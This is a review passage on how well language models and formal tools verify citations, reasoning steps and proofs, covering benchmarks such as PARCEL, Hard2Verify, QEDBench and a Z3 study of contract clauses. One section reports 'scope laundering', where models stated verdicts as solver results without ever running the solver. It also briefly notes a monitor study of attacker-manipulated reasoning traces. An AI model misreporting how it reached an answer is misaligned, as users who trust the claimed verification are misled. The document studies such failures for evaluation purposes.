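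An ordinary text search would catch many of these errors without a language model. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a page as the source of a quotation, the quotation was missing from the page 92% of the time. The search would also flag some correct quotations because of altered punctuation or scanning errors, but a person can clear these quickly.

Stricter instructions helped models catch more wrong pages but also raised more false alarms. Verma told the models to look for quoted words and to reject pages that were merely on topic. On court opinions, GPT-5's recall on wrong pages rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. He concludes that the instructions made models more likely to reject pages in general, not better at picking out the wrong ones. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarm rate tripled to 36.4%. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because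 its recall rose from 36.5% to 51.5% while its false alarm rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

Some of the altered citations may still have been acceptable, since a neighbouring page can support the same point. In a small sample, legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time. True recall could be somewhat higher than he reports, but probably not by enough to make it safe to rely on these models for page references.

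### Why missing support is hard to see

Models do much better when they get a full opinion and a short claim about it. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) built PARCEL, a test of 3,396 claims, from 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The claims are written like the brief explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". The opinions support a quarter of the claims, contradict half, and do not mention the rest.

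The best of seven models, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 97% of the claims correctly, and five of the others reached at least 90%. A model generated the claims from the opinions, so they may be easier or harder to judge than the mistakes in real filings. Gemini 3 Flash also helped build the test, which could have favoured it.

Averaged over the seven models, 15.4% of the claims absent from the opinion passed as supported, compared with 4.3% of the claims the opinion contradicted. A checker can catch a contradicted claim by finding the sentence that conflicts with it, such as one that has "affirmed" where the claim has "reversed". To reject an absent claim, the checker has to search the whole opinion and conclude that nothing in it supports the claim.

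Llama 3.3 70B accounts for much of that gap because it accepted 48.8% of the absent claims. Without it, the averages are 9.9% and 4.3%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates are 3.7% and 3.4%. Failure to notice missing support is thus a serious weakness in some models but a small one in others, so a buyer would have to test the particular model.

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models misjudged and found that models also make errors by using what they know about law in place of the text. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion mentions only a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600(2)(a), the provision covering that offence. Models often marked the claim as supported, but PARCEL counts this as an error because the description is not in the opinion.

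Many lawyers would agree with the models here. Taranukhin and Shwartz call it inferential support when a source supports a claim through a definition or a cross-reference, and this claim seems to qualify once someone has looked up the statute. But the models hadn't looked it up and relied on memory, which could just as easily have been wrong. A careful checker would open the statute and record it as a second source.

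Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models, for example by majority vote, because all seven models were wrong on only eight claims. But their figures give little support to a simple vote. Four or more models were wrong on 158 claims (4.7%), so a majority vote would be about 95% accurate, below the 97% of the best single model. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) adds that when verifiers disagree because some are stricter than others, a vote cannot show how strict they should be. Determining that requires labels that people have checked.

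### Does retrieval solve the problem?

Retrieval is the usual remedy for invented sources. A model can cite a document it has fetched instead of making one up, and the user gets a link to inspect. Fan and colleagues tested this by asking models difficult questions, each with two follow-ups, and requiring citations for factual claims. A separate model then looked up the sources, including full papers where it could, and judged whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the failure rates on questions about research papers.

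| Model | Wrong or invented reference | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed around four-fifths of the bad references for both models. It also cut unsupported content by nearly two-thirds for Opus, but by less than a third for GPT-5.2. With search, the typical failure was citing a real source for a claim it doesn't support. For example, one answer cited the correct paper for SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

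Fan and colleagues suggest that titles appear widely on the web, while a paper's details are often only in its full text. Many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, whereas Opus used encyclopedic pages more, which may partly explain Opus's lower rate. The judging model agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but its errors are unlikely to explain a rate of 51.6%. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

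Search helped less on legal questions. With search, the share of claims with either kind of failure fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Opus but rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2. Commercial legal research tools also retrieve their sources and still make such errors.

Biomedical citations can also point to real sources that don't fully support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations from three models, all to papers or records that exist. By one judging model's estimate, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were the wrong source. A second judging model's estimate for wrong sources was 10.6%. Both models read only titles and abstracts, so some sources rated as partial support may fully support the claim in the body of the paper.

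Retrieval can also cause an error by omitting relevant text. Suppose a search for the appeal deadline returns Rule 4(a)(1)(A) but not 4(a)(1)(B). The model can then report the retrieved text accurately and still give the user the wrong deadline. Comparing the answer with the retrieved text won't reveal the omission. The checker has to search again for exceptions, later changes and contrary authority.

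## Using a second model to find the faulty step

Looking up sources can't show whether a step that cites none is valid, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Someone has to check whether the step follows, which is slow in a long argument. Many people now use a second language model for this.

### The procedure

The user splits the reasoning trace into numbered steps, shows the verifier the problem and the steps, and asks it for the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if there is none.

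Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, illustrate some typical faults with a school problem. Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell altogether? One faulty trace goes roughly like this:

1. Natalia sold 48 clips in April.
2. "Half as many in May" means that May's sales were twice April's, so she sold 96 in May.
3. The total is 48 + 96 = 144.

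The verifier should answer 2. Step 3 adds correctly, but its total is wrong because it uses the 96, so people could disagree about whether step 3 is faulty. Asking only for the first error avoids this disagreement. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also avoids it, by labelling the solution up to each step instead of the step alone. Steps 1–2 contain an error, so steps 1–3 do too.

How the user splits the trace into steps matters. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses a prompt that limits each step to one calculation, factual claim or deduction and makes any skipped assumption a separate step. This should make smuggled premises harder to overlook, since each gets its own number. But a model that splits the trace can also change the argument. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues told a model only to insert line breaks, and it still altered the content of under 1% of the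 solutions.

The verifier also needs criteria for what counts as an error. *OPV* (2025) prompts the verifier to repeat each step before judging it, try counterexamples, and accept a wrong step if the trace later corrects it. Accepting corrected errors suits reasoning traces, which contain many false starts. For legal reasoning, a prompt in *LexReward* (2026) also includes a check for missing essential steps between the premises and the conclusion.

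The verifier may flag a step that comes after the original error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a faulty step can look plausible until its consequences appear later. A verifier might pass step 2 of the clips problem and then flag step 3, because 144 is far too many. The reader should start at the flagged step and work backwards.

### Prompted judges and process reward models

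A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with instructions like those above. It needs no special training and can give a reason for each flag, which a person can check.

Developers train a process reward model on solutions with labelled steps. The model takes the problem and the solution so far, and typically outputs a score for each step. The user picks a threshold, and the first step to score below it counts as the first error. Choosing the threshold requires labelled examples from the same subject, and Sun and colleagues used 40 per subject. Developers also use process reward models to train other models and to choose among candidate solutions.

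What a process reward model learns depends on where its labels come from. Experts can label the steps, but this is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and label the step by how often the final answer is right. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Hard2Verify* between steps that could lead to a right answer and steps that are correct. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it would get a high label because it leads to the right answer, 1/4.

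*LawThinker* (2026) raises a similar objection for law, where both the reasoning and the outcome have to be proper. In its example, a man asks whether he can reclaim child support after discovering that he is not the father. The model wrongly chooses Article 985 of the Civil Code because the wording matches "unjust enrichment", then builds a coherent explanation on it. Every later step might follow from that choice, so the verifier has to check the choice itself.

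### From school mathematics to science and logic

Step labels come mostly from mathematics. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a set of human labels for the steps of mathematical solutions. According to Wang and colleagues, training on these labels worked better than training on final answers alone. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench, a test for verifiers. Experts marked the first error in each solution or confirmed that there was none. The solutions came from twelve models and averaged about seven steps.

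The usual score on such tests is the harmonic mean of the percentage of faulty solutions in which the verifier identifies the exact faulty step and the percentage of correct solutions that it passes. The harmonic mean is low if either percentage is low, so a verifier that passes everything scores zero. Researchers also call this score F1, although the F1 in the citation tests combined precision and recall.

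The table gives this score on three tests. A dash means that the study did not include the model.

| Verifier | ProcessBench (mathematics) | Hard2Verify (olympiad-level proofs) | LSR-Ben (science and logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 78.3 | 37.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 77.8 | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 52.6 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
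| GPT-5, prompted | – | 69.7 | – |
| GPT-5.5, prompted, with extended reasoning | 80.1 | – | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted, with extended reasoning | 84.4 | – | 64.4 |

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to recent competition problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake, or if it used a result without justifying it. Strong models made these errors on their own, and most of the questions have no short answer to check against.

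Weak verifiers failed this test by passing almost every solution. Llama's published scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and located the first error in about 1% of the faulty ones. GPT-5 did best, averaging about 90% accuracy across correct and faulty solutions when it only had to tell them apart, and about 71% when it also had to name the first faulty step. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports a similar gap on traces from models that use tools. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but got the first error right only 65.8% of the time. A verifier's claim that an argument contains an error therefore deserves more trust than its claim about where the error is.

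LSR-Ben extends the test to nine fields, including physics, biology and deductive logic, with 3,595 solutions averaging almost 14 steps. Process reward models and prompted models both did worse than on mathematics. On faulty solutions, the four best process reward models missed the first error 53% of the time and flagged a sound step before it 23% of the time. The four best prompted models missed the first error less often (27%) but flagged a sound earlier step more often (29%). GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning flagged a sound earlier step in 42% of the faulty solutions.

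The process reward models were worst at spotting false outside knowledge, missing 67% of those errors. Most had been trained only on mathematics. VersaPRM, a small model with broader training, averaged 34.1 on LSR-Ben, compared with 26.5 for a mathematics-only model of similar size, so better training data would probably help. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's average from 50.1 to 58.9 but barely helped Gemini 3.8 Flash.

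Wang and colleagues report that their prompted monitor located the first unsafe step with 92% accuracy, which looks much better than all of these results. But their collection includes traces that attackers had manipulated, and each kind of attack left a recognisable pattern that an honest mistake in a derivation does not. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would find ordinary mistakes.

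### The arithmetic of long arguments

If each step of an argument has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 50-step argument has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no errors.

The verifier also becomes less reliable as arguments get longer. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, it will flag at least one step in about 64% of correct 50-step arguments (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Reducing that to 10% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.2% per step.

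Suppose the same verifier flags 90% of faulty steps. Out of 1,000 arguments, it would produce roughly these results:

| | Correct arguments | Faulty arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 385 | 383 |
| Passed | 220 | 12 |

Half of the flagged arguments are faulty, compared with about 40% of all arguments, so a flag is only weak evidence of a fault. A pass is much more informative, since 220 of the 232 passed arguments (95%) are correct, but the verifier passes few arguments.

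Real errors cluster at the hard steps rather than occurring independently, so more than 61% of arguments would be entirely correct at the same average error rate. A verifier's misses also cluster, probably at the steps where a false claim looks like background knowledge, so a pass is less reassuring than the table suggests.

A long argument can be checked in self-contained pieces. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. Another model call collects the objections and assesses which ones matter, so that a proof isn't rejected over a typo.

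Writing out the premises exposes errors in how one part of a proof uses another. In one olympiad solution, an early lemma showed that a set cannot contain both d and −d. The module check caught a later lemma using this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second.

On Hard2Verify, this method and a plain prompted judge each found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modules led to fewer false flags. On longer texts, a set of 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, the method found a larger share of the errors than the judge did. Its weak point is that the model can change the proof unnoticed while rewriting it. Barkallah and colleagues offer an optional comparison with the original to catch such changes.

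They also repeat the whole check up to eight times and reject a proof if any run flags an error. Extra runs can only add flags, so both recall and the false alarm rate rise. If each run independently flagged 10% of correct proofs, eight runs would reject 57% of them.

### Trojan-Bench

A verifier that grades a proof has to find the faults and judge how much they matter. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test of this called Trojan-Bench, which has 48 proofs with grades from 0 to 7. They made it by planting errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The errors should lower the grade by a certain number of points under the marking scheme.

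Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and around 0 for chance-level agreement. It penalises a four-point difference four times as heavily as a two-point one. Two human experts reached 0.76, and none of the 20 models tested matched this.

Models scored highest when they had the reference solution and marking scheme as well as the problem and proof, but still below 0.70. The best score was 0.53 when they had only the problem and proof, which is all a reader of new work has. Without a reference, a grader has to solve the problem before it can judge someone else's solution. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with the reference because they failed to follow it and made things up.

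When the models misgraded a proof, they mostly scored it too high. Of the four models with detailed results, three gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average, even with the reference and after a vote over 16 gradings. The fourth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about half a point too harsh.

Repeating the grading 16 times and taking the most common grade improved agreement by only about 5% over a single attempt. Ospanov and colleagues' method, MABGrader, instead has the model defend each possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each defence is, and the program uses its remaining model calls on the grades that look most promising or that it has tried least. Compared with an ordinary vote, this raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which started at 0.64, gained only 0.02. The method needs a reference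 solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot be used for a new result.

The test is small, and the experts gave the same grade to only 58% of the proofs, though their grades were within a point of each other on 85%. A difference of a few hundredths between models may therefore mean little.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning on school problems. In 55–78% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 models still gave the right final answer, although the written reasoning stayed wrong. Without planted slips, the models reached a right answer after wrong reasoning less than 2% of the time on the same problems. These models were continuing their own work, so the result doesn't carry over directly to verifiers, but it is a reason to test verifiers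 on natural errors too.

### QEDBench

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used natural errors. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Seven models then graded the same proofs. A score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

| Judge | Share of all proofs passed | False acceptance rate |
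|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

GPT-5.2 Pro had the best record, but it accepted 38% of the proofs that the experts had rejected. By these figures, about one in six of the proofs it passed was faulty. A judge's overall pass rate can look right even when many of its verdicts are wrong. DeepSeek-V3, for example, passed close to the same share of proofs as the experts, but it accepted almost 40% of the faulty proofs and rejected 12.3% of the good ones, the highest false alarm rate of the seven judges.

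The faults that judges need to catch can be crude. In one algorithms problem, for example, models assumed that a graph was finite so that their induction would end. As judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlation was weak (about 0.16), and GPT-5.2 Pro did not show it.

Leniency varied by subject. Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high on average, while Grok 4 scored complex analysis proofs 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that human experts let complex analysis proofs skip routine steps, while models mark them down for it. A false acceptance rate measured in one branch of mathematics may therefore be wrong for another.

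Better instructions didn't fix the problem. When GPT-5.2 Pro got a stricter marking scheme that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation, its correlation with the experts barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. A plain pass-or-fail question produced the same leniency. This is decent evidence that rewording the instructions doesn't help these judges, though all of them are now old. Not every model errs towards passing. In the test by Yeadon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 92% of the good physics solutions as faulty.

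An answer key makes the judge's task easier. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) have a model first compare the final answer with the key, then check that each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. On 200 solutions, this filter was 93.5% accurate against GPT-5.4's verdicts, after the researchers settled the disagreements by hand. A smuggled premise could still pass as a standard fact.

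### Shared blind spots

A false belief that leads one model to write a bad step may lead another to accept that step. All three of Gemini's runs on Martin Hairer's question reached the same wrong answer, and Gemini might well have accepted that answer if asked to check one of them. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* cites earlier work in which models judged proofs almost as well as humans but may have done worse on their own solutions.

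Studies disagree about whether AI judges favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found this preference in all four families it tested. In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost none once they had accounted for the quality of the proof and the strictness of the judge. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. Judges in *Who Judges Matters* chose the better of two answers, and a preference for familiar style can decide such a choice. Judges in QEDBench scored each proof against a marking scheme.

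Using a judge from a different model family may remove favouritism, but it does less to prevent shared mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

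A standard formula turns this into an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, this comes to about 1.4. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, about 1.8 here. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

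*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested judges on a task closer to checking a step, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, but Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall relative to independent judges.

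The usual reply is that a panel needs more diverse judges. Kohli cites Verga and colleagues, who found that panels of smaller, varied models beat a single large judge on six datasets. He argues that this finding is compatible with his own, because a panel can easily beat the average judge without beating the best one.

Hossain and colleagues found that using judges from different companies helped little, since errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between Google's own models (0.40). Mixing strong models with small open ones helped more, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

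The gain in accuracy was much smaller. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 90.0% for the six frontier models, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a safety dataset, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%. Adding different models helps, but weak judges also add their own errors. Both studies used short judgments, so the correlations could differ for steps in a long proof.

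A second judge of a different kind may still make many of the same errors as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared prompted language models with two specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated too. On LSR-Ben, however, process reward models and prompted judges tend to err in opposite directions, and Sun and colleagues suggest combining them. Flagging every step that either one flags would raise recall but produce even more false alarms.

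A more promising approach is to give the second check evidence that the first one lacked, such as a cited source, a reference solution or a solver's output. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this for factual claims. It estimates when the members of a panel working without references are likely to have all missed the same false claim, then checks those "accept" verdicts against outside evidence.

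## Translating the argument into formal logic

A solver can supply that kind of outside evidence. It computes whether a set of formulas can all be true together, so fluent wording does not affect the result. But someone first has to translate the argument into formulas. When a language model does this, researchers call it autoformalization, and most errors occur at this step.

### One clause, two queries

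Premises entail a conclusion exactly when they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. To test an inference, the user therefore gives the solver the premises and the denial of the conclusion. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", these statements cannot all be true together, so the inference is valid. Otherwise, the solver can usually produce a counterexample, which is a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

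A further query tests whether P and H can both be true. If they can't, the premises contradict the conclusion. If P is compatible with both H and not-H, the verdict is "neutral", meaning that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, applied this test to non-disclosure agreements. Under one clause, the recipient may use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Does it follow that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement? One way to translate the question is to let x stand for any purpose:

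- P: for every x, if the contract allows use for x, then the other party disclosed the information for x.
- H: for every x, if the contract allows use for x, then the agreement states x.
- Not-H: the contract allows use for some x that the agreement does not state.

P and not-H can both be true. Suppose one company gives another its customer list to plan a joint sale, and the agreement allows that use but never mentions the sale. P and H can also both be true if the agreement does mention the sale, so the verdict is neutral.

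H follows from P if we add an assumption, A: if a party disclosed the information for x, then the agreement states x. By P, any allowed purpose is one for which a party disclosed the information, and by A, the agreement states that purpose. A reader can test A by reading the contract.

Small slips in translation can change the verdict. The clause refers to the "Recipient" and the conclusion to the "Receiving Party". If a model turns these into two unrelated names, the solver cannot connect them and may miss a valid inference. Contradictory premises are worse because they lead the solver to confirm any conclusion. If P can never be true, then P and not-H can never both be true, whatever H is. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the premises alone first and threw out programs in which they contradicted each other.

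Even with a perfect translation, a solver's verdict of "entailed" means only that the argument is valid. The solver would confirm that the wrong answer to Martin Hairer's First Proof question follows from its premises, even though one of them is false.

### Real contracts under strict logic

Wang and colleagues started from ContractNLI, a public dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Its labels record how people interpret the clauses. When they relabelled part of the dataset by the solver's definition, 71 examples changed from "entailed" to "neutral", 18 changed from "contradicted" to "neutral", and 20 changed in other ways. The paper reports 400 relabelled examples, but the labels in its table add up to 500, so the 71 are between 14% and 18% of the total.

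One of the agreements covers anything a party discloses, whatever "way or form" the disclosure or the record of it takes. The conclusion is that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. Wang and colleagues label this conclusion neutral because it requires the extra assumption that speech is a way of disclosing something. Most readers would consider that part of the meaning of "disclose". The missing assumption about stated purposes, by contrast, could easily be false of a particular contract. The count of 71 doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of missing assumption.

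The new labels aren't perfectly strict either. In one example, the recipient has to return all tangible information and confirm the destruction of everything held electronically. Wang and colleagues say this contradicts "Receiving Party may retain some Confidential Information". But an employee may remember some of the information, and memories are neither tangible nor electronic. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and they disagreed mostly about whether an example was entailed or neutral. A logician settled those cases.

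The researchers then added altered versions of some examples, bringing the set to 610, and tested five models. Each model labelled the examples directly from the text, then translated them into formulas and gave its own verdict on the formulas. The researchers also ran the formulas through a solver called Z3. The last two columns show the share of all examples that were neutral but came out as "entailed".

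| Model | Accuracy from the text | Accuracy from the formulas, without Z3 | Accuracy with Z3 | Wrongly "entailed", from the text | Wrongly "entailed", with Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 12.6% |
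| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 11.3% |

Accuracy with Z3 looks poor. Two of the five models scored below the 48% they would have got by giving every example the most common label. Much of the lost accuracy came from broken programs. Each model could repair its code up to three times, but Llama still had no usable program for 28.7% of the examples, DeepSeek for 23.6% and Qwen for 15.6%. Without those examples, DeepSeek's accuracy with Z3 would be about 59%, still below its 68% from the text.

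The last two columns matter more to someone using the solver as a verifier, because a wrong "entailed" means accepting a faulty inference. Z3 cut these errors by more than half for every model, although some of the drop came from programs that returned no verdict. It also led to more false alarms. With Z3, the share of examples that GPT-OSS marked neutral when they were really entailed rose from 6.5% to 18.1%.

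Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. Their figures support this for Claude, Qwen and Llama, but the other two models did slightly better working from the text. Claude's results with Z3 are also hard to interpret, because the paper's breakdown of wrong labels accounts for only 12 of Claude's 25.5 percentage points of error. None of the five is a current frontier model, and newer models probably write better programs.

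### Reporting a solver run that never happened

The prompt for the middle column told the models to reach their verdicts by running the solver, but they reported verdicts without executing the code. They often answered "entailed" or "contradicted" when Z3, run on the same formulas, returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. It occurred in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

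These verdicts may have been right about the contract. Claude's own verdicts on the formulas were right more often than Z3's. But the account of where they came from is false, so this is a failure of faithfulness. A user who accepts an answer because "the solver confirmed it" has only a language model's opinion, with all the blind spots that models share. An easy remedy is to have ordinary software run the program and show the solver's own output.

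Running a real solver doesn't protect against invented premises, because a solver such as Z3 treats every premise it is given as true. In one example, a contract requires either party to return all materials on request. The model's translation added permissions, further return obligations and a clause that survives the end of the contract, none of which are in the text. The prompt had asked the model to write out background legal assumptions, which may have encouraged these additions.

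Formal notation makes an argument's premises easier to find, since some of them might never be stated in prose. The solver can use only the premises it is given in a list, so a reader can ask where each one came from.

### Which assumptions may a reader add?

Lawyers have good reason to object to the strict labels, because they draft and read contracts against a background of statutes, past decisions and trade custom. Wang and colleagues give the example that contractual duties don't extend to illegal acts, a limit that contracts rarely state. Someone who refuses to assume it is misreading the contract. On this view, many of the solver's neutral verdicts are false alarms.

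Harmful assumptions can look the same as harmless ones. "The agreement states the purpose of the disclosure" sounds as safe as "speech is a way of disclosing", but the whole dispute may depend on the first. The solver can show that an inference needs an assumption, but whether a lawyer may rely on that assumption is a legal question, and the answer can vary by jurisdiction.

Wang and colleagues propose dividing the work accordingly. The solver would find the smallest set of assumptions that turns "neutral" into "entailed" or "contradicted", and a lawyer would accept or reject them. In the customer-list example, the lawyer would see only A and could check the agreement for it. This seems a sensible use of a lawyer's time, but Wang and colleagues did not test it. The solver would also need a restricted list of candidate assumptions, because otherwise it could always assume the conclusion. If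 a model writes that list, the lawyer will see only assumptions the model included.

### Premise trees

A reasoning trace is often longer than a contract clause and can run to over a hundred steps, so a solver needs a record of which earlier steps each one depends on. A premise tree provides this by linking each conclusion to its premises.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool based on this idea. It splits a reasoning trace into sentences and sets aside those with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". For each remaining sentence, a model identifies the earlier steps that are its premises. The tool checks factual claims by web search, and a model translates each inference into formal logic for Z3.

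Suppose a model is asked how many years passed between the Hubble Space Telescope's launch and 2025. Its reasoning trace gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. A solver should accept the subtraction because it follows from the premise. The web search should flag the premise because Hubble launched in 1990.

Chen and colleagues tested the tool on 13 traces containing 1,171 hand-labelled, checkable sentences. The baselines were GPT-5 with two prompts from earlier tests.

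| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5, BIG-Bench prompt | 65.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5, DeltaBench prompt | 4.1% | 5.1% |

ReasonDiag missed a fifth of the errors, and GPT-5 with the better prompt missed a third. But about seven in ten of ReasonDiag's flags were false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose this trade-off by having the tool flag a factual claim whenever its search finds conflicting sources or no sources, which raises recall without using formal logic. Chen and colleagues don't report results for the solver alone, so its contribution is unknown.

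The paper doesn't make clear what the solver tested. It states that any gap in the logic makes Z3 return "unsatisfiable", which is the reverse of the standard test. If the program combined the premises with the conclusion instead of its denial, it would catch contradictions but miss gaps.

The tree is useful even when the verdicts are unreliable. In one trace, a model had to find how many at-bats a baseball player had in 1977. It recalled some statistics, adding "but I'm not sure", and later steps treated them as settled. Those later steps gave no sign that the statistics began as a guess, but a participant in the study discovered this by following the links back from the final answer.

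### What a proof assistant guarantees

Solvers work best on short inferences that they can settle automatically. For a long mathematical proof, a person or a model writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and the proof assistant checks each one, so no step can rest on an appeal to "standard arguments". If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms used in the proof.

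Lean also checks that the parts fit together, which was the weak point in the surface-smoothing proofs from First Proof. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how this helps mathematicians collaborate by letting them break a problem into chunks, solve them separately and reassemble them with confidence in each piece.

The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Lean treats a plain numeral as a natural number by default, and its division of natural numbers rounds down. Both 13/34 and 1/4 therefore equal 0, so Lean will correctly accept a proof that 13/34 = 1/4 as a theorem about natural numbers, even though the two fractions are not equal.

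Authors can also leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", or add an axiom. A standard command makes both easy to find by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, but Lean has no command for checking whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes, in discussing another recent result, that even a machine-checked proof needs people to examine its formal statement. They have to read the statement and every definition it relies on, including definitions inside definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

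### Formal structure in ordinary language

Much research mathematics uses objects that Lean's libraries don't yet define. Barkallah and colleagues note that formalizing such work can take months or years of expert effort, even with a lot of help from AI. Their alternative is the module-by-module check described earlier, which they call pseudo-formalization. It borrows the structure of a formal proof, so the links between modules cannot form a loop, which rules out circular arguments. A language model does the checking instead of Lean, so the result isn't guaranteed to be correct.

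They also tried the method on 16 solutions from the second round of First Proof. Referees had found 24 errors in 13 of them and none in the other three. One run of the method using GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with 77% precision, while a plain prompted judge found 54% with 76% precision. Repeated runs raised the method's recall to 71% but barely changed the judge's.

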